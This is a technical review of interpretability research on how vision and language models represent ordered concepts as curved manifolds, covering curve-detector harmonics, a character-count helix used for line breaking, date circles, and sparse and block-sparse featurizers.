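As the orientation of a drawn curve goes from 0 to 360 degrees, the block's output traces a closed loop. The first three harmonics of this loop account for 59%, 18% and 12% of its variance. The first harmonic has a different value for every orientation. The second repeats every 180 degrees, so it has the same value for a curve and its upside-down version, and the third repeats every 120 degrees.

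Any closed loop, even a noisy one, can be written as a sum of harmonics, so finding some higher harmonics is not surprising in itself. The researchers therefore compared the result with two others. They fed the block only the first harmonic of the network's response, and then the first harmonic plus random noise with as much variance as all the other harmonics together. The first harmonic alone produced no others. With the noise added, the second and third harmonics each had about 0.04% of the variance, so the measured values were more than 300 times as large.

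| Variance in each harmonic | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's response to curves | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
| Output of the block | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| First harmonic plus noise, through the block | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Ideal neurons active within 45° | 45.2% | 31.4% | 16.3% | 5.6% |

The comparison rules out both noise and the block as the source of the higher harmonics. These harmonics are stronger in the network's response than in the block's output, so the block captures them less fully than the first harmonic. In the network's response, neighbouring orientations are on average more than twice as far apart as they would be on a plain circle with the same variance.

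The last row of the table is calculated, and it suggests that the harmonics come from the shape of the neurons' tuning curves. When neurons have identical tuning curves centred on different orientations, the share of each harmonic in their joint response depends only on the shape of the curve, not on the number of neurons. For a tuning curve that follows the top half of a cosine wave and reaches zero at 45 degrees, the calculated shares are close to those of the network. A narrow tuning curve contains higher harmonics, just as a short click contains high frequencies.

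The harmonics and the narrow neurons are therefore mostly two descriptions of the same fact. The tuning curves from 2020 already imply the harmonics, and Gorton's ripples from 2024 are what higher harmonics look like, although Fel, Kowal and Byun describe the harmonics in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* as learned symmetries and a previously undocumented property. The block adds a measurement of each harmonic's strength. It also shows that a method can recover the whole ring as one object without a researcher first picking out the relevant neurons.

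### Neurons that repeat every 180 degrees

In 2020, Olah and colleagues noticed that the responses of some families of curve-detecting neurons repeat every 180 degrees, although a curve looks the same only after a full turn. *Structuring Sparsity* concludes that the responses repeat this way because these neurons read from the second harmonic.

A response that repeats every 180 degrees can contain only even harmonics, because odd harmonics change sign after half a turn and even ones do not. This is true wherever the neuron gets its input, so the mathematics is consistent with these neurons depending on the harmonic found in the block but does not show that they do. To show this, researchers would have to remove the harmonic and check whether the responses disappear. The analysis recorded responses to drawn curves and did not include this test.

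A weaker form of the same pattern appears in earlier layers. Curve detectors in the two layers studied before mixed3b have "echoes", which are small responses to curves facing the opposite way. At 180 degrees, the even harmonics add to the response and the odd ones subtract from it, so an echo means the even harmonics are strong relative to the odd ones. The main curve detectors in mixed3b have no echoes, so their odd harmonics must be strong enough to cancel the even ones at 180 degrees.

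Straight lines may be part of the explanation. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) trained a relative of the SAE on mixed3b's responses to images at 16 rotations, together with their mirror images. The curve features it found matched themselves only after a rotation of 360 degrees, but a line feature matched itself after 180. Because a response to lines repeats every 180 degrees, it can contain only even harmonics.

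A short arc is nearly a straight line, and the curve neurons respond weakly to straight edges. Part of the second harmonic in the curve block might therefore represent line orientation, and straight edges would activate that part too. If so, curves and lines would share dimensions, a small case of packing two concepts into one space. None of these experiments tested whether they do, since *Structuring Sparsity* measured the harmonics only on drawn curves.

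### Do the curve neurons save space?

There is strong evidence that the curve neurons jointly represent one manifold. A single neuron's activity leaves the curve's orientation ambiguous, but the neurons' joint activity follows a ring as the curve rotates. It is less certain that later layers use the ring as a whole. The hand-built network shows that separate neurons with the right connections can reproduce the responses without any part of the network using them as one object.

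The ring uses ten neurons, far fewer than the 360 a network would need with one neuron for every degree, but more than the three that could store the same angle and its strength. The ring also curves through more than two dimensions. Its first three harmonics take up six dimensions and hold 86% of the variance in the network's response, and the fourth brings this to eight dimensions and 94%. Ten neurons can span at most ten dimensions, so this leaves little room for anything else, at least in those neurons.

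The additional dimensions may be useful, since a curve has properties other than its orientation. A tightly bent arc contains a wider range of orientations than a shallow one and excites each neuron over a wider range, and a complete circle contains every orientation. The pattern of activity can therefore carry some information about how sharply a curve bends, how strong it is, and whether there is more than one. Two dimensions, a sine and a cosine, would lose most of this information. *Structuring Sparsity* predicts that deeper layers should combine curvature with position along an object's outline, as neurons in the visual area V4 of monkeys do.

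The curve detectors pack many values of one concept into a few dimensions, but this alone does not fit many concepts into one layer. If every concept in mixed3b had eight dimensions of its own, the layer would have room for only 60 concepts. The curve detectors would help the layer fit more only if they also carried information about other things, and the 2020 study concluded that they have no meaningful second function, or at most a rare one. Their responses also changed little with colour, brightness and texture, which suggests that those features cause little interference.

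Other neurons in the same layer seem to have mixed roles. Gorton's SAE split neuron 376, which responds to boundaries and prefers fur on one side, into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. The double-curve neurons also respond to more than one orientation, although both roles may belong to the same concept. Neither result shows that the ten ordinary curve detectors represent anything unrelated to curves.

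The best evidence of sharing comes from a later experiment in Gorton's paper on the missing curve detectors. When she trained an SAE on the whole of mixed3b, many features seemed to be spread across branches, although she had assumed that each would stay within one. No feature lay entirely within the 5×5 branch, where the known curve detectors are. The features most concentrated in that branch tended to be curve detectors, but even the most concentrated one had only about 80% of its positive weight there. Each curve feature therefore has at least about a fifth of its positive weight on neurons in other branches.

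Those other neurons probably have other functions, in which case curves share part of their representation with other concepts. But an SAE also gives weight to neurons that merely tend to be active at the same time as the curve detectors, such as boundary detectors that respond to the edge of the same round object. To test whether the representation is shared, researchers would need to present curves together with unrelated features and measure how far those features shift the orientation that the network reads out.

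## What do language models do with counts, dates and other ordered concepts?

The most thoroughly traced concept manifold in a language model is the one Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count the characters in a line. Gurnee and colleagues followed it from the parts of the network that build it to the predictions that depend on it. Other studies have found curves, loops and sheets for dates, places and numbers, but it is often less clear whether the models use them.

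### Breaking lines at a fixed width

Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited width, so a language model that predicts such text has to predict where the lines end. The model receives the text as a list of tokens (words or pieces of words, each with an identifying number) that aren't labelled with their lengths, so it can't see when a line is full as a person can. It has to infer the line width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line, and check whether the next word fits in the remaining space.

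In one prompt, lines have at most 50 characters. The last line has reached 42 characters, and the next word is "aluminum". With the space before it and the full stop after it, the word needs ten characters, but only eight are left. The model correctly predicts a line break, with a probability of 0.79.

For larger tests, the researchers removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and inserted new ones at line widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, the model predicted breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line.

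### The count as a curve

A linear probe, a linear function fitted to read a quantity from the activations, explained 98.5% of the variance in the character count after layer 1. Many curves that span several dimensions would pass the same test, so this result doesn't establish that the code is one-dimensional. For example, height rises steadily along a helix, so a linear probe can read the position from the height alone and miss the other coordinates.

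To find the other coordinates, the researchers averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and computed the principal components of the 150 averages. Six components accounted for 95% of the variance. The averages form a helix-like curve in the first three components, and the next three add a more complex twist. Averaging removes the variation between tokens with the same count, so the 95% doesn't include it. Individual estimates are noisier, which explains the typical error of about five characters.

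The researchers also analyzed the model with a relative of the SAE that had ten million features. Ten of these features together cover the curve, each responding to a range of counts. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from 45 to 65, so a count of 50 activates both. The ranges widen as the count grows. Activations rebuilt from these ten features alone follow the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

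The features covered very similar ranges of character counts across dictionaries of different sizes. This differs from the toy circle of Michaud and colleagues, which SAEs kept dividing into shorter arcs. Some features did split in another way, though. Three of them cover roughly the same range, 20 to 45 characters, but respond differently depending on the line width.

### How attention heads build the curve

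Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head gives every earlier token a weight and outputs a weighted sum of vectors computed from those tokens.

Each token's embedding already contains the token's length, and several attention heads in layer 0 use these lengths to make a rough count of the characters so far in the line. For the first few tokens of a line, such a head attends to the previous line break, and then it spreads its attention over recent tokens. Suppose a head stays on the line break for four tokens and can then spread its attention over eight more. Tokens average about four characters, so if all the attention is on the line break, the head's output represents a count of about 16. If none is, the current token must be at least twelve tokens into the line, and the output represents about 48. The head also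 corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average.

The output of each of these heads lies almost on a straight line, but their sum is curved because they respond to different ranges of counts. If one head moves the sum from (0, 0) to (1, 0) over the first 20 characters and another moves it from (1, 0) to (1, 1) over the next 20, the path turns a corner. More heads with overlapping ranges produce a smoother curve in more dimensions. Five heads in layer 0 predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Heads in layer 1 refine this estimate, and eleven heads from both layers reach 0.97.

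### Comparing the count with the line width

The model stores the width of each line at the token for the line break, on a curve similar to the one for the current count. Because the two numbers are stored at different tokens, an attention head has to compare them.

An attention head computes the weight it gives an earlier token by multiplying the current token's activation by one matrix and the earlier token's by another, then taking the dot product. In what Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, these matrices rotate the curve for counts relative to the curve for widths, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The line break then gets a high weight whenever the current line is almost full, whatever the line width.

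The three-harmonic ring from the earlier section illustrates this. Suppose a head shifts counts by eight characters and the current count is 42. The table compares the head's scores for three line widths on the ring with the scores from a one-dimensional code, where each score is the product of the count and the line width.

| Line width | Characters left | Score on the ring | Score on a line |
|---|---|---|---|
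| 50 | 8 | 1 | 2,100 |
| 60 | 18 | 0.63 | 2,520 |
| 70 | 28 | −0.08 | 2,940 |

When the numbers lie on a straight line, the score rises as the end of the text line gets further away. Shifting and stretching the numbers can reverse this, but it can't make equal scores correspond to equal distances. For example, if the model stored the width as 200 minus its value, a count of 42 in a 50-character line would score 42 × 150 = 6,300. A count of 63 in a 100-character line would also score 63 × 100 = 6,300, even though 37 characters remain in that line and only 8 in the first.

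This argument rules out a purely one-dimensional code, but not a code with an additional constant coordinate. If the model stored the count as (count, 1) and the head turned the width into (1, −width), their dot product would be the count minus the width. This code would still have the poor resolution of a line, so the case for a curve depends on resolution as well as on the need for rotation.

A single boundary head can't distinguish all the relevant numbers of remaining characters. For example, the head that the researchers labelled 0 has similar outputs for 5 and 17. Two other heads in the same layer have different offsets, so their outputs change most in other ranges. The three outputs add up to an evenly spaced curve in two dimensions, which distinguishes all the relevant values.

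### Does the next word fit?

Near the end of the network, the model combines the number of characters left with the length of the word it expects next. For each of these two quantities, the researchers averaged the activations at every value from 1 to 15 characters. They found that the two sets of averages lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Each set forms a curve that bends only moderately, probably because representing 15 values requires less resolution than representing 150.

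This makes it simple to decide whether to break the line. If one axis shows the characters left and another the length of the next word, "aluminum" is at (8, 10). The diagonal separates the points where the word is too long from the rest, so a flat boundary is enough. When the researchers applied such a boundary to real text, it had an AUC of 0.91, which means that it correctly ranks a random token followed by a line break and a random token that isn't 91% of the time. Some of the errors arise because the model doesn't always predict the next word correctly.

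### Testing whether the model uses the curve

To test whether the model relies on the count subspace, the researchers set that part of the activation to zero in one early layer. This made predictions much worse where a line break came next, compared with removing a random subspace of the same size, but had little effect elsewhere. They also replaced the count of 42 in the "aluminum" prompt with other values by changing only the six-dimensional part of the activation, and this was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break.

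Knowing the mechanism also helped the researchers find inputs that break it. Some attention heads that attend to the previous line break also respond to "@@", which marks a place in certain code files where counting may have to restart. Inserting "@@" into the prompt disrupted the model's line-break prediction, although the line was no longer than before. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and most of the exceptions were related to code.

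These tests are strong evidence that the model packs many values of one concept into a few dimensions and uses that representation. They provide little evidence about whether other concepts share those dimensions. In a footnote, Gurnee and colleagues warn that a subspace isn't necessarily reserved for the features found in it, because many others could overlap with it. They consider the character count less suited to such sharing because its subspace is "densely active". Nearly every token has a position in a line, so the count would almost always interfere with a concept that shared these dimensions.

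The removal test can't show whether other concepts share the six-dimensional subspace. If another concept lay in a random direction of a layer with 4,096 dimensions, only about 0.15% of its squared length would fall within the subspace. Removing the subspace would hardly affect that concept, even if thousands of such concepts overlapped there.

### A comparison that doesn't need the curve

A model can also have a curved representation but use only one direction of it. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) studied how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picks the larger of two numbers. The model's number representations are curved, but changing their position along a single direction was enough to change its answer.

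The model compares the numbers in three steps:

1. An attention head copies the first number to the position of the second and places it along a nearly perpendicular direction. The pair is now a point in a plane.
2. Neurons in layer 14 compare the numbers within limited ranges.
3. Neurons in layer 15 combine these partial results into one direction that indicates which number is larger.

Only twelve neurons perform most of this computation. Hindupur and colleagues note that their tests show the directions are sufficient but not that they are necessary, because the model may be able to reach the same answer in other ways.

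This is consistent with the line-breaking result. Qwen's attention head only copies a number, whereas Claude's boundary heads do the comparison themselves. The numbers in the Qwen experiment were also at least 10 apart, so a coarse code was enough. Claude's final step is similar to Qwen's, with two quantities in separate directions and a flat boundary between the outcomes. Models may therefore need the curvature only for some operations on an ordered concept.

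### Days, months and features that don't split

The search for such shapes in large language models began in earnest with Engels and colleagues in 2024. They wanted a way to find multi-dimensional features without knowing which concepts to look for, and a test for whether a feature is more than a collection of simpler ones.

They began by grouping the atoms of an SAE by the similarity of their directions, which gave 1,000 clusters for one layer of GPT-2. They then rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time and measured two properties of the resulting cloud of points:

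- The separability index is the mutual information between the two coordinates of a plane, at the rotation that makes it smallest. A value near zero means that the feature splits into two independent parts.
- The mixture index is the largest share of the points that fits into a narrow band. A high value suggests that the feature consists of parts that are never active together, such as a separate direction for each breed of dog.

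A feature that can't be split in either way is called irreducible. When features were ranked by a combination of the two measures, the circles for days, months and years came 9th, 28th and 15th, but the months fell to 105th when the measures were combined differently. The test is also a matter of degree. For the days of the week, the band held 47.5% of the points, compared with about 22% for an evenly filled circle. Engels and colleagues found few other clusters they could interpret, and they didn't know whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

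To test whether models use the circles, the researchers then gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly. GPT-2 also has circles, but it answered only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing.

In Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the researchers replaced the starting day's position on the circle with another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer. In Mistral 7B, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

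These experiments show that the model uses the circle to represent the starting day in the calculation, but not that it adds by rotating around the circle. The 2024 version of the paper also reported a circle for the calculated answer and suggested that the model might use trigonometry. The main text of the final version leaves this out. Feucht and colleagues later found that Llama-3.1-8B adds months as ordinary numbers.

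### What lies between the days?

If the weekdays form a continuous ring, moving an activation gradually from Monday to Tuesday should change the model's behaviour gradually. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fitted smooth curves through Llama 3.1 8B's activations for weekdays and months, and separate curves through its output probabilities. Distances along the activation curves correlated strongly with distances along the output curves.

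Gupta and colleagues found that the ring doesn't store the time of day. They also show that the effect of moving along the ring depends on the layer. In layer 28, near the output, moving along it changed the predictions fairly smoothly. In layer 2, the same movement had little effect near each day and a sudden effect between days. The smooth change in layer 28 may only reflect how directly that layer's activations set the output probabilities.

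When a sentence was uncertain between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved towards the centre of the ring as the odds became more even, rather than round the ring into the gap between the days. At even odds, its average distance from the centre was 21–27% smaller than when the sentence named one day with certainty. This fits Olah's account of linearity, in which the angle gives the value and the length gives the intensity. The result may not apply to concepts with continuous values, because there are only seven weekdays.

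### Time and place in Llama 2-7B

Modell examined how Llama 2-7B represents the release years of 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, and the locations of 17,381 places in the United States. For each one, he recorded the activation at the last token of its name.

An ordinary linear probe tries to predict a fixed quantity, such as the year. The manifold probe also searches for the smooth functions of the year that the activations predict best. After finding one function, it looks for another that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. It then fits a direction in activation space to each function. If z is the year, f₁, f₂, ... are the functions and u₁, u₂, ... their directions, the estimated manifold is

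φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + ...

For a flat circle, the two predictable functions would be a sine and a cosine. For release years, the most predictable function was almost the year itself, but further functions were predictable too, so the curve bends. After a rotation, the first five functions roughly separated the decades, and the probe predicted them with an R² between 0.34 and 0.44 on held-out works.

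Places needed far more dimensions. Modell used 32 functions of latitude and longitude, and after rotation many of them picked out individual states. A flat map would need only two dimensions, whereas 32 is not far short of one for each of the 48 contiguous states. A concept with a low intrinsic dimension can therefore still occupy many dimensions.

To test whether the model uses the curve of years, Modell added φ(z) for a target year, multiplied by 100, to the activation for each of 1,400 works. He then measured the probability that the model would give a release year within two years of the target. This probability rose most when he changed the activation around layers 8 and 14, and changes from layer 20 onwards had no effect. The model still nearly always answered with a year, except when the target was in the 1950s.

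The steering worked only partly and had to be strong, since φ(z) is scaled to match the natural differences between works. The probe also assumes that a work's year is independent of everything else about it, but disco songs, for example, cluster in the 1970s, so some of the fitted directions may represent genre instead of time.

### Different questions, different shapes

*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2026) compares such shapes across models and prompts. The method starts with a proposed shape, such as a circle, which determines how far apart any two values should be. It then fits a three-dimensional projection of the activations to match those distances as closely as possible, and measures the error on new examples. This is repeated for seven shapes to find the one that fits best.

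The prompts describe three people and end with a question about them, such as "The first person that took a bus was". At the last token of the prompt, the same shape fitted best in Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma 2 2B for each of these tasks:

| Information in the prompt | What the model has to find | Best-fitting shape |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in a year | The earliest | Circle |
| Dates in a year | The one in a given season | Separate clusters |
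| Events of the 20th century | The oldest person | Semicircle |
| Intervals from daily to every six years | The most frequent activity | Logarithmic line |

Larger Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, gave the same shapes for these tasks. For cities around the world, a sphere fitted better than a flat map.

The two rows about dates use the same kind of sentences, so the question may be what changes the shape. The difference could also come from the method, which finds a projection that matches a proposed shape, because the same activation can contain both a circle of dates and clusters of seasons in different dimensions. Tiblias and colleagues consider it possible that models keep several valid shapes at once. Several shapes often fitted almost equally well, and it took repeated resampling to establish which fitted best.

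The task also doesn't fully explain the circle. Finding the earliest date in a year requires the order of the months from January to December, but not a link from December back to January. The circle may come partly from word statistics, as in the theory of Karkada and colleagues.

The researchers also added random noise to the activations for dates in the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B. Noise in just two dimensions of the fitted subspace lowered accuracy, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This shows that the information about dates is concentrated in a small subspace. Noise would damage any encoding stored there, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model needs the circular shape.

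The Llama models tended to be more accurate on tasks where the best shape fitted more closely (rank correlation 0.51). This relationship did not hold between model families. The circle fitted to dates had less than half as much error in Qwen2.5-3B as in Llama-3.2-3B, but Qwen answered only 36% of the questions correctly, barely better than guessing among three names, while Llama answered 81% correctly.

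### Training a model to have a better shape

A more direct test is to improve the shape and see whether the model's answers improve. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) did this in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* with Llama-3.1-8B, which represents character counts on a helix-like curve. They trained a small set of additional weights to move the activations towards an ideal version of the curve, without rewarding correct line breaks. On lines of up to 300 characters, the average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on line breaks.

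They also trained the model on questions such as "What month is four months after June?", which it answers using the number circles that Feucht and colleagues described. Accuracy dropped quickly when the starting month's number plus the number of months to add exceeded 12.

| Version of the model | Month questions correct |
|---|---|
| Original | 36.3% |
| Trained on correct answers | 71.9% |
| Trained only on the ideal circles | 73.3% |
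| Original, with the improved circles copied in | 37.3% |

The sharper circles explain at most part of the improvement, because copying them into the original model did not help (last row). Copying the 16 directions in which the activations had changed most recovered most of the gain, so training on the circles must also have changed something outside them that the model needs to answer correctly.

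## What do methods designed to recover concept manifolds find?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers picked a concept, such as the month or the character count, and then looked for its shape. This approach can't show how common concept manifolds are or reveal ones that nobody thought to look for. A method that starts from the activations alone might do both. The usual choice is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but each of its atoms is a single direction. In April 2026, Bhalla and colleagues therefore examined what happens when an SAE has to represent a manifold.

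### Capture, shattering and dilution

An SAE can rebuild every activation accurately and still scatter a concept across its dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways for it to represent a manifold:

- In capture, a small fixed group of atoms spans the whole manifold. The group has no more atoms than the manifold has extrinsic dimensions, and the same atoms are active for every value.
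- In shattering, separate atoms cover separate stretches of the manifold and are rarely active together.
- In dilution, many redundant atoms overlap. Several are active for any one value, but no small group is enough for the whole manifold.

For example, suppose the months lie on a flat ring. An SAE that captured the ring would use the same few atoms for June and December, in different proportions. If it shattered the ring, it would have a separate atom for each month. If it diluted the ring, it might use thirty atoms, with five or six active for June and some of those also active for May or July.

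By the strict definition, the group that captures a flat ring has at most two atoms. But most SAEs don't allow negative activations, so two atoms can represent only a wedge of the plane, and a ring centred on the origin needs at least three atoms.

Bhalla and colleagues proved that an SAE that accurately rebuilds a manifold spanning k dimensions also captures it if three conditions hold: k atoms in the dictionary span the same subspace as the manifold, no two atoms in the dictionary overlap by 1/(2k − 1) or more, and the encoder searches for the best atoms one at a time. The overlap limit is 0.33 for a flat ring and 0.09 for the six-dimensional curves from earlier sections. Ordinary encoders compute all the activations in a single step, and the theorem doesn't establish whether training would produce a dictionary that meets the first two conditions.

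### What SAEs do with known manifolds

To see what training does produce, the researchers built artificial data from 48 known manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. The manifolds were six variants of each of eight shapes, including segments, circles, spheres, helices and Swiss rolls (sheets rolled into a spiral). Every data point was the sum of points on four of the manifolds. The researchers then trained SAEs with 512 atoms, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once.

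The SAEs captured the manifolds best with about four active atoms. With fewer, unrelated manifolds shared atoms, and with many more, redundant atoms covered the same regions, a problem called dilution. Even the best SAEs can't have captured everything, because four of these manifolds span about ten dimensions on average, while four atoms span only four dimensions.

The test also involves less packing than it seems. The extrinsic dimensions of the 48 manifolds add up to about 126, so they could all fit into 128 dimensions without superposition. Their subspaces overlap only because the researchers placed them at random angles.

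### Dilution in a language model

Bhalla and colleagues then studied layer 19 of Llama 3.1-8B, where d is 4,096. They collected activations for nine concepts, including colours, temperatures, ages, weekdays and years, mostly from simple sentences in which only the value changed. They also trained five types of SAE on ordinary text. The types differ mainly in how they keep activations sparse, for instance with a penalty, a learned threshold or a fixed number of active atoms.

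For each concept, the researchers reconstructed the manifold from SAE atoms, adding at each step the atom that most improved accuracy. On average across concepts and SAE types, accuracy levelled off only when the number of atoms was well above the manifold's extrinsic dimension. The SAEs had therefore diluted the manifolds, even though they explained about 85% or more of the variance in the activations.

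On the curve for years, some atoms carried information about the decade, while others were active only for years with the same last digit. An atom of the second kind responds at many separate places along the curve rather than covering one stretch of it. This is probably because Llama 3.1 splits a four-digit number into its first three digits and its last one, and the researchers recorded activations at the last token.

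SAEs with different designs learned dictionaries whose atoms matched poorly. But their activations matched closely when the researchers compared them only on points from one manifold. The SAEs therefore preserve the manifold's geometry, though no single atom reveals it.

To check that the model itself uses these shapes, the researchers moved activations in small steps from the average for one range of values to the average for the next. After a sentence about the temperature, the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly as the activations moved. The researchers moved the activations along their principal components rather than along SAE atoms, so the result is evidence about the model but not about the SAEs.

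### Grouping atoms that fire together

A researcher might recover a manifold spread over many atoms by finding the atoms that belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped atoms with similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead grouped atoms by when they are active. They argue that direction is a poor guide because the atoms that capture a manifold can be perpendicular to each other, and so can atoms for distant stretches of it.

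Simple correlation has two problems. An atom that is nearly always active appears together with everything, and two atoms can be correlated only because both are related to a third. To separate these effects, the researchers used the Ising model from physics. If sᵢ is +1 when atom i is active and −1 when it isn't, the probability of a whole pattern is proportional to

exp(Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ).

The number hᵢ accounts for how often atom i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is zero if atoms i and j are independent given the states of all the other atoms. It is positive if they tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Capture therefore gives a small group with positive couplings, shattering gives a large group with negative ones, and dilution gives a mixture.

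The researchers compared five measures of similarity on nine atoms, three each for colours, weekdays and temperature. The couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one atom is active given that another is, separated the three concepts most clearly. Similarity of direction failed to separate them. The method was then applied to a whole SAE, where it found groups for temperature, colour and political leaning without labels, as well as a new group for the degree of measurement error in scientific text.

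This is a small test, and Bhalla and colleagues themselves call such grouping an unreliable workaround. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) report in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* that they had little success with similar methods on SAEs for vision models. One difficulty is that atoms for December and Christmas also fire together, although they belong to different concepts.

### Giving each concept a block

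*Structuring Sparsity*, which appeared two months later, builds the groups in from the start. Its block-sparse featurizers (BSFs) assume the additive model described earlier, with each manifold inside its own small subspace. A BSF works in three steps:

1. The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, which gives a long list of numbers. The list consists of blocks with b numbers each.
2. The BSF computes the length of each block's vector, keeps the k longest and sets all the others to zero.
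3. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by a direction of its own and adds up the results, to rebuild the activation.

Suppose two blocks have the values (3, 4) and (4.5, 0). Their lengths are 5 and 4.5, so if only one block can stay active, the first does and keeps both of its numbers. An SAE that kept the two largest of the four numbers would keep 4.5 and 4 but lose the 3, which would put the first concept at the wrong place on its manifold. Rotating the first block's axes could turn (3, 4) into (5, 0), but its length would still be 5, so the selection depends only on the subspace, not on the directions that span it.

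The paper tests three versions of the BSF. The vanilla version learns its encoder and decoder separately. The Grassmannian version uses the same directions for both and keeps the directions within each block perpendicular. The Group Lasso version shortens every block by a learned amount, which removes the short ones, so the number of active blocks can vary.

The length of an active block indicates how strongly the concept is present, as an SAE atom's activation does, and the numbers inside the block give the position within the concept's subspace. If a block held the months, its length would show that the text mentions a month, and its angle would show which one. Because a block's axes are arbitrary, the researchers plot positions along the principal components of the block's contributions. The BSF finds the subspace but not the manifold's shape.

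In DINOv3, one block responds to rabbits' faces, and different positions in it correspond to the nose and the eyes. To test blocks against a known quantity, the researchers rendered twelve 3D objects under a moving simulated sun and searched for blocks that varied with the lighting. The length of one block closely followed the brightness of every object. This is good evidence that the block represents brightness, but it doesn't show that the block needs several dimensions to do so, since a single direction can also represent how bright an object is.

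A BSF trained on the image generator SDXL had a "pretzel" block. Setting this block to various values from real activations produced different kinds of pretzel. Nearby values gave similar images, but the block's axes had no clear meaning.

### How well do blocks recover known manifolds?

*Structuring Sparsity* used a more crowded version of the artificial test, with 128 manifolds in 128 dimensions. Half were straight segments, and the rest came in seven other shapes, including rings, disks and spheres. The manifolds' extrinsic dimensions added up to 237, so they were in superposition. But only four were active at a time, and these spanned at most 12 dimensions.

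For each manifold, the researchers found the block whose activity best predicted the manifold's presence, then measured how much of the manifold's contribution this block rebuilt on its own. All three BSFs scored an R² between 0.93 and 0.97, compared with 0.53 for an SAE. An ideal decoder that knew the active subspaces scored 0.99.

Most of the researchers on this paper and on Bhalla and colleagues' paper work at Goodfire, and several worked on both, so outside tests are valuable. Jerpelea and Ananthram, at Columbia University, built a similar set of manifolds and tested only the Grassmannian version. Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, rebuilt the test with Goodfire's published code.

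| Method | *Structuring Sparsity* | Chang and Krutsylo | Jerpelea and Ananthram |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.53 | – | 0.36 |
| SAE, atoms grouped after training | – | – | 0.60–0.65 |
| Vanilla BSF | 0.93–0.97 | 0.97 | – |
| Group Lasso BSF | 0.93–0.97 | 0.93 | – |
| Grassmannian BSF | 0.93–0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

Both outside tests confirm that blocks recover these manifolds much better than single atoms do. The Grassmannian version, which produced most of Goodfire's results on DINOv3, did less well in both. The settings differed, which may explain part of the gap. For instance, Jerpelea and Ananthram used three-dimensional blocks, and Chang and Krutsylo used four-dimensional ones.

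Jerpelea and Ananthram also made some manifolds more likely to occur together. The BSF still scored 0.77, while the scores for the two ways of grouping SAE atoms fell from 0.65 to 0.59 and from 0.60 to 0.41.

All these tests favour BSFs because the data are sums of a few points, each from a low-dimensional subspace, which is exactly what a BSF assumes. The manifolds also have the same average size, which makes selection by length easier. In a real network, a weakly present concept could have a shorter vector than the leakage from stronger ones.

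*Structuring Sparsity* tested two rival methods on the same data, and both scored higher when their assumptions matched the data better. MFA, a method for language models, treats each activation as belonging to one region of the space, with its own centre and subspace, so it can't represent a sum of four manifolds. It scored 0.38. When the researchers used MFA's subspaces but allowed several to add up, the score rose to 0.88. SMixAE, which already uses small groups of numbers, rose from 0.71 to 0.85 when the researchers allowed negative values and selected groups by length for each input. These results show that additive blocks suit additive data, but they don't show that real activations are additive.

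### When concepts and blocks don't match

Even on artificial data, a block doesn't always hold one whole concept. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten BSFs that differed only in their random starting point. Segments, spheres, helices and tori each nearly always ended up in a single block, but other shapes were split between two blocks in some runs. Every manifold was in a single block in at least one run, so all of them can be recovered.

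The two blocks usually held nearly perpendicular parts of the manifold. For a split Swiss roll, one block might hold the spiral and the other the width, so neither looks like a section of the whole shape. This differs from how SAE atoms shatter a manifold. A researcher who examined only one block might mistake it for a complete, simpler concept.

Giving the BSF exactly as many blocks as there were manifolds didn't prevent the splits. Allowing eight active blocks instead of four caused every manifold to split. This matters for real networks because nobody knows how many concepts are active in a given activation.

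Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the problem with a new selection rule. If two blocks overlap enough, only the stronger one can be active, so each block has to rebuild the whole manifold by itself. On the data with correlated manifolds, BSFs recovered 90% of the manifolds well with this rule, up from 77% without it.

The opposite mistake also occurs, with up to three straight-line features sharing one three-dimensional block. The researchers tried to prevent this by mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions, but training didn't match the blocks to the right features. Once a feature had settled in a block of the wrong size, it stayed there because moving it would have raised the error for a long time.

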